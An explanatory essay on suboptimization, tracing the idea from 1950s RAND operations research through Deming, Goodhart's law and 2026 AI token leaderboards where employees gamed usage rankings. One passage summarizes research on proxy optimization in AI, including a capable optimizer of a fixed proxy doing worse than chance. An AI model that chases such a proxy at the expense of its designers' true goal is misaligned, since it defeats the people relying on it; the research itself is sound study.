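# Suboptimization: How Improving the Parts Can Harm the Whole

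## The origin and meaning of suboptimization

Suboptimization originally meant decision-making by one part of a larger system according to that part's own measure of success. No one can run every detail of a large firm, an army or a city government, so the people at the top leave most choices to departments, and each department picks the best option available to it. The term was neutral in this sense, but people now usually use it to mean the harm to the whole that results when a part does well by its own measure.

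In *Suboptimization*, Watkins describes school administrators who worry about theft and guard equipment so closely that students cannot use it at all. Thefts fall, perhaps to zero, but the students are no better off than if all the equipment had been stolen. The administrators may have calculated correctly, but they counted only stolen items and ignored whether students could use the equipment, which is why the school owns it.

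Writers usually trace the idea to a 1953 paper by Charles Hitch, who headed the economics division of the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California that advised the US Air Force. Hitch wrote for practitioners of operations research, which *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, by his RAND colleague McKean (1953), described as the use of scientific method to help people choose among alternative means to their ends. The field came into wide use during the Second World War, on problems such as which formation bombers should fly to reach targets deep in Germany. *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955) pointed out that much of that problem was already settled. The analysts knew the aircraft, the bombs, the targets and the enemy's defenses, and the obvious test of a formation was how few planes it lost for a given amount of destruction. After the war, RAND's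 analysts took on questions such as which bombers to build for the decade ahead, where almost none of these things were fixed and it was unclear what test to use.

### The criterion problem

One of RAND's own studies was an awkward example. In March 1950, a team under Edwin Paxson finished a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union, covering some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) lists the team's tests: damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. Based on these tests, the team recommended cheap turboprop bombers over jets. Critics at the Air Force's own university objected that the study assumed small budgets and a single strike, and so placed no extra value on a bomber that could return and fly again. The Air Force stayed with jets. Watts thinks this was right, partly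 because the B-52 is still flying. The team could not have known that in 1950, but it could have seen the problem with assuming a single strike.

Ratios like these leave out the total amount achieved, a flaw McKean later illustrated with figures that Watts reproduces. One bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion. Another destroys 200 targets for $50 billion, or 4 per billion. The first destroys more targets per dollar, but a country that chose it might lose a war because it destroyed too few targets.

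Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, argued that the usefulness of an operations study depends on how shrewdly its designers choose their criterion, the test by which they rank the options. The literature had neglected this choice, and analysts took the first plausible measure they thought of. If they thought of several, they tried them all and compromised among the answers, or left a commander to do so. Hitch considered a flawless calculation on the wrong criterion to be "answering the wrong questions", and he warned that the new quantitative methods could be worse than useless to clients in government and industry.

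Three years later, Hitch (1956) was harsher in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a comment on a conference address. In his experience, results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, yet analysts spent most of their debate on the model. He cited one published case, a study of airport parking lots, but did not count cases. He suspected that his colleagues avoided the subject because criteria involve value judgments, which seemed unscientific to them. Some let the customer choose the criterion, while others computed results for every criterion they could think of and took a kind of majority vote, as if all criteria deserved equal weight.

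McKean argued that analysts cannot avoid the problem by maximizing what the client really wants, because nobody can observe that directly. He imagined a machinery firm comparing ways to deliver parts to its customers. Ideally, its researchers would project the profit under each delivery system and choose the most profitable one. They probably cannot do that with any confidence, so they use a more manageable criterion, perhaps the cost of a given number of deliveries. McKean called such criteria "proximate indicators". The usual word now is proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure or reward directly.

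He illustrated how badly a proxy can mislead with a joke about a motorcycle policeman outside Chicago. The policeman judged his progress by how fast he was closing on the car ahead. One day a motorist with a souped-up engine let him come near and then accelerated away. The gap opened so suddenly that the policeman thought his motorcycle had stopped, and he got off to look at it.

These cases differ from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, because nobody in them games the measure. A criterion that was poor from the start misleads even an honest analyst who uses it once.

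### Choice below the top

Hitch was writing about criteria, and he discussed suboptimization as one reason good criteria are so hard to find. McKean, whose address elaborated on Hitch's paper, thought the point would be clearer if he first separated two ideas.

Every real study is an incomplete optimization. A full one would weigh all possible uses of one's resources, under all possible outside events, by the decision-maker's true goal, and real studies fall short on all three. The machinery firm's researchers may compare railroad shipment with a fleet of trucks and never think of air freight. Management may move the plant next year and reverse their answer. The researchers will also judge by a stand-in for profit, since even "maximum profit" has no clear meaning when one policy pays sooner and another pays more but risks a huge loss. McKean saw no way to show that incomplete optimization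 generally leads toward what people want, and he said that some cases of it may do worse than flipping coins.

McKean described suboptimization as a special kind of incomplete optimization, distinguished by the level at which someone chooses. He defined it as choice among a relatively narrow list of operations or resource allocations by an administrative level other than the highest. Congress and the President divide a budget among departments, the departments divide their shares among projects, and so on down to the foreman who sets a work schedule. Even one person can suboptimize, as in McKean's example of someone who first splits an income among food, clothing and housing, and later, "at a lower level", picks a pair of shoes without reconsidering the rent.

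The narrow view has its own dangers. Suppose the delivery department's managers find that running their own trucks is the cheapest way to get parts to every customer within 48 hours. Moving those parts by truck instead of rail may leave other departments shipping their goods in part-filled railroad cars, which costs more. The delivery managers feel their own costs directly but may never see this one. McKean compared this to a factory that burns soft coal and leaves its neighbors with the laundry bills, a comparison he took from Hitch. Hitch drew on economics deliberately. In a sentence that *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* quoted later in 1953, he called economic theory the only discipline he knew that had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level suboptimization relate.

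Neither McKean nor Hitch concluded that people should stop suboptimizing. McKean ended by saying that "we have to live with" it, and Hitch used simple arithmetic in 1955 to show why. Even if a bomber development problem is cut to ten variables with only two possible values each, there are 2^10, or about a thousand, systems to compare. With four values each, there are 4^10, or more than a million. Computers can now compare a million systems easily, but, as Hitch also pointed out, someone still has to find data for all of them, and a broader study has room for less detail. He added that scientists and engineers had made almost all their progress in very narrow contexts, by "wearing blinders".

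So the practical skill is knowing which problems analysts can safely separate from the larger one. Hitch gave two examples from Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force. He thought they could not separate the question of whether to base bombers at home or overseas, because foreign bases had political and strategic effects far outside the command. But once the Air Force had decided to keep some bombers at home, the choice between extending their range with bigger aircraft or with refueling in the air affected little else of importance. Analysts could make that choice by working out which method would destroy the most targets for the command's budget.

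McKean's rule for choosing the lower-level criterion was to use the sort of test that top executives would use if they had to examine that particular problem themselves. This is in tension with his earlier point that department heads may find it computationally impossible to judge their options by the standard that suits the whole firm. Hitch's 1956 comment suggests a reply. He wrote that the whole point of his article on suboptimization was that an analyst can recognize the general features of the global problem without solving it in all its complexity. This seems right for a case like range extension. It helps less where the general features are in dispute, and Hitch conceded elsewhere that nobody had a clear working statement of what the Air Force was for.

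### The convoy screen

The same 1956 comment gives the best illustration of a lower criterion that fails to fit a higher one. Hitch was replying to Professor Koopman, who had discussed formations of warships that screen a convoy against submarines and had suggested judging their defensive value by the probability of keeping enemy submarines from getting through. Hitch allowed that this criterion might do for some highly constrained low-level problem, but it looked to him like a casual choice. He pointed out that the surest way to keep submarines from penetrating the screen is to leave all the ships in harbor.

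Adding a condition that the ships must sail rules that out, but the criterion then favors extremely dense screens. Because a navy has a limited number of escorts, denser screens mean that fewer convoys can be screened. Suppose, for illustration, that a navy with 60 escorts can give ten convoys six escorts each or three convoys twenty each, and that submarines penetrate 30 percent of the thin screens and 5 percent of the dense ones. By Koopman's measure, the dense screens are far better. Yet on average seven convoys cross untouched behind thin screens, and fewer than three behind dense ones. Hitch asked whether enough shipping could still cross the Atlantic with so few screens, since that was the purpose of the escorts.

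A further constraint could presumably rule out screens that are too dense, and another could deal with the next absurd result. This led Hitch to warn against criteria that need repeated constraints to stop them from giving absurd results. Constraints are normal in any such study, but having to keep adding them for this reason is a bad sign, because each one supplies a piece of the higher goal that the criterion left out. An analyst in this position would do better to start again from the flow of shipping.

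### Three uses of the word

Hitch may not have coined the term. Watts quotes a RAND paper of January 1951, by Armen Alchian and five co-authors, that already uses the phrase "suboptimizing procedures", and in 1953 McKean wrote of a kind of optimization that "has been termed" suboptimization. The term's meaning has since changed, and at least three meanings are now in use.

McKean's use of "suboptimization" as a neutral name for delegated choice survives among systems analysts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization*, an online glossary entry credited to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, defines the word as analysis that assists a lower-level decision as a step toward a higher-level objective. For example, planning a city's streetcars is suboptimization if the larger aim is good public transport. The entry adds that analysts must always suboptimize, which suggests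 that it doesn't use the word to mean a mistake.

The word also names a method of solving one problem piece by piece. RAND researchers used it roughly this way in 1951, as did *On Suboptimization* (Danskin, 1966), which dealt with allocating resources among groups of systems. Even a single analyst with power over everything might work this way to keep the mathematics manageable. But solving the pieces separately loses the connection between them. Hitch gave the example of a convoy formation that must both attack submarines and protect ships. He said one cannot find the best formation for attack, then the best for defense, and somehow combine them. He likened this to a known error in probability, treating the expected value of a function of two variables as the function of their expected values. (If X and Y are always equal, and are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average of X times Y is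 one half, while the product of their averages is one quarter.)

In the third use, suboptimization is a fault. Merriam-Webster defines it as "inadequate or flawed optimization", especially of a part of a system rather than the whole, and Watkins says the term refers to a common policy mistake.

This last meaning appeared early. McKean described a football player who performs "a series of marvelous sub-optimizations" on a 90-yard run to the wrong goal, and he thought that the constant need to suboptimize helped lure people toward bad criteria. RAND's catalogue entry for Hitch's paper, *Suboptimization in Operations Problems*, lists the "possibilities, limitations, and dangers" of the practice. By 1965 the danger had been stated as a principle. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Suboptimization* cites a work of that year by Machol for the claim that optimizing each subsystem independently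 will not in general produce the best system, and that improving one subsystem may make the whole worse. F. Heylighen's 1993 essay, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The problem of suboptimization*, shifts from one meaning to the other. It introduces the word as a name for the piecewise method, but by the end its example of a "suboptimizing decision" is a car buyer's refusal to pay for a catalytic converter, when everyone, including the buyer, would breathe better air if all buyers paid. Management writers, notably W. Edwards Deming, brought the critical sense to a wider public.

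These texts establish a sequence of dates but give little evidence of who influenced whom. The prefix may have contributed to the change in meaning. McKean used "sub" to refer to a lower level of the organization, but a reader new to the word will take it to mean "below the optimum". *Suboptimization* (Gass and Harris, 2001), an entry in an encyclopedia of operations research, defines the term as solving a problem by a procedure that does not guarantee the best answer, and does not mention parts and wholes. "Avoid suboptimization" is sensible advice to a manager in the critical sense, but in McKean's sense it would mean deciding everything at the top, which he and Hitch both thought impossible.

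## How better parts can make a worse whole

McKean's delivery managers hurt their firm by pushing a cost onto other departments, so it did not show up in their own accounts. Suboptimization in the critical sense can also happen when parts get stuck because they would have to change together, or when a part pursues a number that no longer tracks the goal.

### External effects

An external effect is a cost or gain that one part's choice causes in another part and that its local measure leaves out. (A local measure is the criterion by which one part chooses, or by which managers judge it.) For any choice,

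change in the total = change in the part's own result + changes it causes in the other parts' results.

People who judge a decision by the part's own result count only the first term on the right. For a yes-or-no decision, ignoring the second term does harm only when it has the opposite sign and is larger in absolute value.

In his summary of Deming's 1993 book *The New Economics For Industry, Government & Education*, Martin reports Deming's example of a car company that could have spent $30 more on an engine to cut the cost of the transmission by $80, a net saving of $50. The people responsible for the engine turned the idea down because it would have reduced their segment's profits. On 100,000 cars, that refusal would cost the company $5 million.

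The engine department was right that its costs would have risen by $30, so measuring them better would not have helped. If the transmission department had paid the engine department, say, $50 per car, both would have been better off. This is the idea behind internal prices.

External effects can also be gains. McKean pointed out that a firm delivering parts in its own trucks can advertise on their sides. If the trucks cost the delivery department $2,000 a year more than air freight, but the advertising is worth $5,000 to the sales department, the delivery managers will choose air freight and the firm will be $3,000 worse off.

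Waiting time is easy to miss because it doesn't count against any department. In reply to Hunter's blog post on Deming's ideas, *Optimize the Overall System Not the Individual Components*, a reader described results from a "penny game" played at work. People in a line each flip ten coins and pass them on. Suppose there are four people and each flip takes a second. If everyone finishes all ten coins before passing any, the last coin reaches the end after 40 seconds. If they pass coins on in pairs, it gets there after 16. Passing more often interrupts people, but even if this makes everyone 30 percent slower, the last coin takes only about 21 seconds. The reader's team found the same pattern, with each person taking 21 to 44 percent longer but the whole job finishing in less than half the time. A manager who timed each person separately would have chosen the slowest arrangement. The team's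 results come from one informal trial, but the arithmetic in the four-person example doesn't depend on them.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a state in which no member can do better by their own objective by changing only their own behavior. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) points out that when members pursue individual objectives, the equilibrium they reach may differ from the team's best outcome. Judging everyone by the team's total instead takes into account all of each member's effects on the others, but it does not guarantee the best result.

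### Failed coordination

Suppose two units of a firm each choose between two systems, A and B, and managers judge both units by the firm's total. The total is 10 if both use A, 15 if both use B, and 4 if they differ. Both currently use A. If either unit switched alone, the total would fall to 4, so neither switches, and the firm stays at 10 when it could reach 15.

Neither unit is selfish or mistaken about the numbers. A unit that wanted the highest expected total would switch only if it thought the other's chance of switching at the same time was more than 6 in 17, or about 35 percent. One meeting might solve the problem. But a manager who tests improvements one unit at a time will see each one fail, and may conclude that A is best.

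Team theory, the mathematics of decisions by several people with a common objective, calls this kind of resting point "person-by-person optimal", meaning that no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own strategy. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that a team's best set of strategies always has this property. But a set of strategies can have the property without being the best, as A-A shows.

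*Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates a reassuring result due to Radner. If the team's cost is a convex and differentiable function of its members' actions, then under some further conditions, a set of actions that no member can improve alone is the best for the team. Roughly, the cost surface is a smooth bowl, and if it doesn't slope down in any one member's direction, it doesn't slope down in any combination of those directions. The A/B example has two separate low points, so the theorem does not apply.

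Improving one part at a time can also stall when profit doesn't change smoothly. Suppose that an engine and a transmission each cost $1,000 to make and that a car containing one of each sells for $3,000. One plant makes 100 engines a day and another makes 100 transmissions, for a daily profit of $100,000. An extra engine or an extra transmission alone adds $1,000 in cost and no revenue, but one more of each adds $1,000 in profit. There is only one hill to climb here, but it has a sharp ridge, and changing the output of just one plant lowers profit by stepping off that ridge.

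*Complementarities and Systems*, an article on Japanese economic organization, applies similar reasoning to whole economies. It argues that firms elsewhere cannot expect Japanese results from copying single practices without the complementary ones. If so, a failed trial of one practice would be weak evidence against the full set. But the same argument could be used to defend a set of practices that has never worked, so it needs some independent reason to think that the practices depend on each other.

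### Bad proxies and Goodhart's law

In the engine and A/B examples, every number measured what it was supposed to measure. McKean also worried about local measures that do not, such as a foreman's count of rejects per month, which the foreman could reduce by simply making less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when choosing by an imperfect measure becomes useless or harmful. They wrote the measure as

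M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. In most of their results, ξ is independent of G. Someone who picks the options with the highest M gets some combination of high G and high ξ, and the question is which of these dominates as the choice becomes stricter.

In a simplified version, half of a large set of options are good (G = 1), half are bad (G = 0), and a committee accepts only those scoring at least m. The committee therefore accepts a good option if its discrepancy is at least m − 1 and a bad one if its discrepancy is at least m. The table shows the share of accepted options that are good for three kinds of discrepancy, each with a standard deviation of 1.

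| Cutoff m | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 64% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With a normal distribution, large discrepancies become rare so quickly that the bad options' one-point handicap matters more as the cutoff rises. With an exponential distribution, needing one more point always cuts an option's chances by the same factor, so raising the cutoff doesn't change the handicap's effect. With a power law (here the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −2.5), a discrepancy of 20 is almost as common as one of 19, so one point of real merit hardly matters and the committee chooses almost at random.

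El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results of this kind for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential discrepancy, the average goal rises at first and then stays flat, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With a power-law discrepancy, it rises and then falls back toward what random choice would give, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. They call this a strong Goodhart's law. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation among top scorers shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. A measure can therefore be a good guide to ordinary options and still fail among the highest scorers, even when nobody games it.

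The power-law case led them to a severe rule of thumb. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule does not always hold. When they also gave the goal a power-law distribution, the harm in one computed case began only at a selection of about one in four million, rather than near one in 256 as the rule of thumb would imply. If the goal's tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, so that extreme merit is more common than extreme error, the measure stays excellent however strictly one selects.

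El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system with only one part, an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose preferences drift toward what they have already seen. They chose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that underestimates this drift. Across all versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, where the highest score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that Goodhart's law can apply without a divided organization. The engine example shows the converse, that suboptimization can occur without a faulty measure.

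Poor measures and problems passed to other people often occur together. Bellows's *More reflections on additivity, including hole reinforcement circles and golf balls* describes a manager who had machinists compete to shorten their own tasks. The winner made small holes in a metal housing and saved time by no longer removing the sharp edges around them. Speed was a poor measure of good work, and the sharp edges were left for whoever handled the housing next.

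A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and uses "benign" for cases where optimizing the measure remains useful. It also describes a case in which harm comes faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, so the table's lesson about tails does not always hold. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable optimizer of a fixed proxy does worse than a policy chosen with no information. Making the proxy good enough to avoid this would take an impractical amount of information about what its designers want. Under the same conditions, an optimizer with the right limits on its capability does produce gains.

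So there may be a point at which to stop improving the measure, but it is hard to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that it can't be found in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal or know how likely large gaps between the measure and that goal are. This seems right, but it is less of an obstacle where people can check the goal directly from time to time and stop when the measure rises but progress toward the goal does not. A factory, for example, can inspect some of its finished goods.

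### When the pieces can be solved separately

In a separable system, the total is the sum of the parts' results, and no part's choice affects another's result. If the parts share nothing, each can simply do its best. If they share a budget, someone has to divide it, but each part can still be analyzed separately. Danskin gave the argument. Suppose the best overall plan for two parts gives the first a budget of a. The first part must then use a as well as possible, since otherwise one could raise the total by improving its result without affecting the second's. An analyst can therefore find the best each part could do with every possible budget, and then compare the ways of splitting the money.

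*A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (Marshall, 1953) proves, for a simple case, the theorem behind Hitch's "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. In its familiar form, the rule is to divide the budget so that the last dollar brings the same return in every department. If it brings more in one department than in another, moving a dollar to the first raises the total. Suppose one department returns 6√x on a budget of x and another returns 8√y on a budget of y, with 100 to divide between them. The returns on the last dollar are 3/√x and 4/√y, which are equal when x is 36 and y is 64. The total return is 36 + 64 = 100. An even split returns about 99, while giving 90 to the first department returns only about 82.

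McKean applied similar reasoning to equipment a firm already owns. The cost of using idle trucks for deliveries is their value in their best other use, not their original price. He thought private firms usually handled this well because market prices guided them, but he worried more about government, especially the military.

The equal-returns rule relies on diminishing returns. Suppose two departments turn budgets of x and y into x² and y², and have 10 to divide. Returns on the last dollar are equal when each gets 5, but that split gives 50, the worst possible total, while giving everything to either department yields 100. In *Decentralized Resource Allocation with a Modicum of Increasing Returns*, Marglin (1963) explored how far decentralized methods could work without assuming diminishing returns. When returns increase, an analyst can still compare every possible split, as in Danskin's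 procedure, but cannot safely stop at the first one where returns are equal.

An opponent can cause a different kind of failure. Danskin showed that solving piece by piece also works for some games in which one side tries to raise a total and the other to lower it. He assumed a solution in pure strategies, meaning that each side has a definite choice that is best against the other's. One can then hold the opponent's choice fixed and treat the problem as ordinary maximization. The method can fail in what he called max-min problems, where one side commits first and the other responds. Danskin had in mind defenses that a country must build "in concrete" long before an attacker, who can see them, decides where to strike.

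For example, suppose a country has 10 aircraft at a northern base and 10 at a southern one, and its enemy can make one raid. The country can either build shelters at the northern base or buy 2 more aircraft for it. With shelters, a raid there destroys only 2 aircraft. With the extra aircraft, a raid there destroys 8 of the 12. A raid on the southern base destroys 5. If the country builds shelters, the enemy raids the south and 15 aircraft survive. If it buys aircraft, the enemy raids the north and 14 survive, so shelters are the better choice.

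Now suppose the northern commander solves the northern problem alone, assuming that the raid goes south as in the overall solution. With no raid to fear, the commander buys aircraft and expects 12 to survive instead of 10. The enemy sees this and raids the north instead, leaving the country with 14 aircraft. The enemy's free choice of target connects the two bases, even though the total number of survivors is just the sum of those at each base.

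Danskin's own example had three systems and budgets that each side could divide continuously. The second system received nothing when he solved for all three together, but it received something when he solved for only the first two, using their share of both budgets. A published version of the note, *Letter to the Editor—On Suboptimization*, states the condition for failure more generally: the first side can guarantee less by moving first than it can get by moving second. In the example of the two bases, these values are 15 and 17. Danskin concluded that analysts facing conflict cannot be sure of solving the whole by taking the parts one at a time. His warning still holds, though his result for games shows that conflict alone does not rule the method out.

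### Deming's claim about optimized parts

In Martin's summary, Deming claims that if the components of an organization are all optimized, the organization will not be, and that if the whole is optimized, the components will not be. This is a much stronger claim than that improving the parts can harm the whole.

This is false as a general law. A bowling team's score is the sum of its members' scores, so the team bowls as well as possible when every member does. If four bowlers average 180, 170, 160 and 150, the team averages 660, and if each improves by 10, it averages 700. Even when parts are interdependent, what is best for one part can also be best for the whole. If the engine change had saved $30 on the engine as well as $80 on the transmission, the engine department would have adopted it and the company would have saved $110.

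In *The Degree of Interdependence*, Hunter quotes Deming contrasting a bowling team, where each member plays solo, with an orchestra, where the players are there to support each other. Deming thought a business was probably more interdependent than an orchestra, and that the need for communication and cooperation grows with interdependence. Bellows quotes a line from the 1993 book in which Deming says that the efforts of a company's divisions "are not additive". Deming's claim therefore seems to be about organizations that are not separable, which makes it more reasonable, but even there "will not" should be "need not". Hunter uses the weaker form, writing that optimizing the components does not necessarily optimize the system.

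How much this matters depends on the organization. Deming also said that a company with a top man in every position could lose to one whose people were half as good but worked together. A reader of Hunter's blog objected that the four fastest runners would make the fastest relay team, unless they could not pass a baton. Another replied that even runners of equal speed might do better in a different order, if some were better at handing over the baton and others at taking it. Both have a point, but most of a relay team's time is the sum of four separate runs, so it makes sense to choose fast runners first and then work on the handovers. A conglomerate of unrelated businesses may be much like a relay team, while a car company whose engine and transmission designs constrain each other is less like one.

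## How organizations set local measures and try to align them

A car company's president could have overruled the engine department, but no president can review every such decision. The economist Arrow (1963), in *Control in Large Organizations*, compared a manager to a communication channel with limited capacity. Management writers thought one person could supervise only about six subordinates effectively. At six per manager, a firm of 1,500 people needs about five levels, and information from the shop floor passes through three managers before it reaches the president. Each manager hears more than they can pass on, so people lower down, who still have the details, have to make some of the decisions.

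A manager who delegates a decision still has to say what counts as a good one. The obvious standard is the effect on the firm's profit, but department heads may be unable to work that out. McKean added that as a firm grows, people in its lower departments become confused about its objectives. Hunter suggests that firms also use narrow measures because holding each department to its own results is much easier than managing the whole. Most firms see the risk of narrow measures and require departments to consult each other, but Hunter thinks this usually has little effect because people concentrate on what they are accountable for.

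### Why ratios mislead

Many of the measures that worried McKean were ratios. A sales department may try to maximize sales per dollar of selling expense, and a production department may try to minimize cost per unit. A government office may judge itself by licenses granted per dollar or letters written per typist. McKean thought the right standard was generally gains minus costs, not gains divided by costs.

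The two standards conflict because dropping any activity with a below-average return improves the ratio, even if the activity is profitable. Suppose a sales department spends $100,000 to sell $1 million of goods, on which the firm makes $400,000 before selling expenses. Spending another $200,000 would sell another $1 million of goods and add $200,000 to profit. But sales per dollar of selling expense would fall from $10 to about $6.70, so a department judged by that ratio would forgo the extra sales.

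Judging a department by its unit cost can lead it to produce too much. If a plant has fixed costs of $100,000 and each unit costs another $10 to make, then 10,000 units cost $20 each and 20,000 units cost $15 each. The plant's manager looks better after making 20,000, even if the firm can sell only half of them and has wasted $100,000 on the rest. The foreman's count of rejects, though not a ratio, is also incomplete, because it leaves out the output lost when the line slows down.

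Ratios do no harm when the denominator is fixed. If the sales department must spend exactly $100,000, the plan with the most sales per dollar spent also has the most total sales.

### The token leaderboards

In 2026, employees at several technology companies competed to use the most AI, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Tokens cost money, so this was like ranking sales departments by how much they spent on selling.

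At Meta, one employee independently built a ranking called Claudeonomics, which listed the 250 employees, out of more than 85,000, who used the most AI tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reported that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which Munis estimated could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees kept AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running for hours to raise their totals. The ranking's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said it had not asked the creator to do so.

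According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, a group of Amazon employees built a similar ranking, Kirorank, to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. Some staff then gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon closed Kirorank in May and said it had served its purpose. Employees quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that they were using AI too little.

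Neither ranking was an official target. Amazon's official target was for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week, and Meta had a separate official dashboard of token use. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, noted that several employees thought managers were watching anyway. So official pressure probably helped drive the informal contest. A developer can meet a weekly-use target with one small task and gains nothing from a second, while a ranking by volume always rewards using more than other developers.

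Amazon has since adopted a measure of how regularly developers use AI to write useful code, but it still counts tokens. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to the company's engineers, calls such measures "deeply flawed" and warns against making them targets, yet says they correlate well with the results that matter. It advises managers to find out why the lightest users use so little AI and whether the heaviest users are delivering more. The second check is sensible because a measure can track results well overall but poorly among the top scorers.

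These reports show that people gamed the rankings and that this cost money, but they do not measure the net effect on output. The correlation at Amazon does not settle the question, because stronger teams may have taken up AI sooner. Meta's chief technology officer said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, but this is his impression of one person.

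A contest may also do some good. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an article for the software research group DORA, Conaway (2026) says that about 30 percent of developers have little or no trust in AI's output, and a ranking might get some of them to try it. Conaway still thinks the harm is greater, and mentions reports of developers hiding their best methods from colleagues to stay ahead. To find the net effect, a company would have to compare the finished work of similar teams with and without a ranking.

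### The cost of a sales commission

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured the cost of a local incentive more carefully at a leading vendor of business software. The vendor's commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, which gave salespeople a reason to bunch their deals together. Larkin compared the prices they agreed to in quarters when they had a financial incentive to close a deal with their prices in other quarters.

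A commission rate that rises with quarterly sales can tempt salespeople to offer discounts that leave the firm with less money. Suppose the rate is 5 percent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15 percent on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million has a customer willing to pay $500,000 next quarter, when the salesperson's total sales will probably stay below $1 million. Waiting would earn the salesperson $25,000. A 20 percent discount that persuades the customer to sign now would earn the salesperson 15 percent of $400,000, or $60,000, but the firm would keep only $340,000 after commission instead of $475,000.

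Larkin found that salespeople accepted significantly lower prices when closing a deal would raise their commission, and estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. Further tests indicated that the vendor's efforts to charge customers different prices did not explain the result. The estimate covers only mispricing at one company. A flat commission would have removed the reason to bunch deals, but it might also have attracted weaker salespeople or led the sales staff to work less hard.

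### McKean's three checks

McKean advised anyone making a choice for one department to consider what its resources would be worth elsewhere, how the choice affects costs and gains in other departments, and whether the department's criterion fits the aim of the whole firm.

The token rankings do badly on all three. Computing for pointless tasks cost Amazon money it could have spent elsewhere. Other people may also have to deal with the output. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. And a firm wants finished work, which a token count does not measure.

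The third check is the hardest to apply because few goals involve only one variable. Customers who order machine parts want them delivered quickly, reliably and in good condition. McKean said that an expert on storing petroleum could list a dozen or more properties to specify, including sediment, color and gum content after a given number of months. Even with such a list, someone must decide how much of one property to give up for another. If neither the researcher nor the client can decide, McKean thought, the researcher can only do "consumers' research", setting out what each option costs and provides, and leave the client to choose.

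The checks also depend on someone wanting to help the whole firm. The engine department refused the change because of the effect on its own profits, and reminding it of the saving on transmissions would not have changed that effect.

### Internal prices

An internal price gives the engine department a reason to consider the transmission department's costs. If the transmission department pays p dollars per car, the engine department gains p − 30 and the transmission department gains 80 − p, so any price between $30 and $80 makes both better off. Within that range, the price only determines how they share the saving.

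The two departments may still fail to agree. If the engine department claims that the change costs it $90, hoping to settle for $70, the transmission department may conclude that there is nothing to gain and drop the idea. Top management could impose a price, but to be sure the price was in the right range, it would need both departments' figures, and then it could simply order the change. Internal prices are more useful when one price can guide many small decisions that top management doesn't want to examine.

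By 1953, the US Defense Department had begun to sell some goods and services to its own units instead of handing them out free on request. McKean thought that soldiers who bought their clothes from an allowance would look after them much as the Department wanted. They would have to pay for replacements themselves. But if they also had to buy their rifles and grenades from that allowance, McKean thought their choices might suit the Department poorly. Soldiers who saved money on grenades could endanger others nearby.

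Employees at Amazon and Meta did not pay for the AI tokens they wasted. Charging each team's budget for its tokens would discourage pointless tasks, but also experiments that mostly benefit other teams. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Uber set a cruder limit, capping each employee at $1,500 a month after the company spent its AI budget for 2026 in four months.

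Arrow described a way to price goods that departments regularly supply to each other, without management having to collect every department's costs. Management guesses a price, and each department says how much it would make or use at that price. If a foundry would supply 80 castings a day at $40 each and the machine shop wants 120, management raises the price. If both choose 100 at $50, management keeps that price. Under certain assumptions, this process approaches the best plan for the whole firm.

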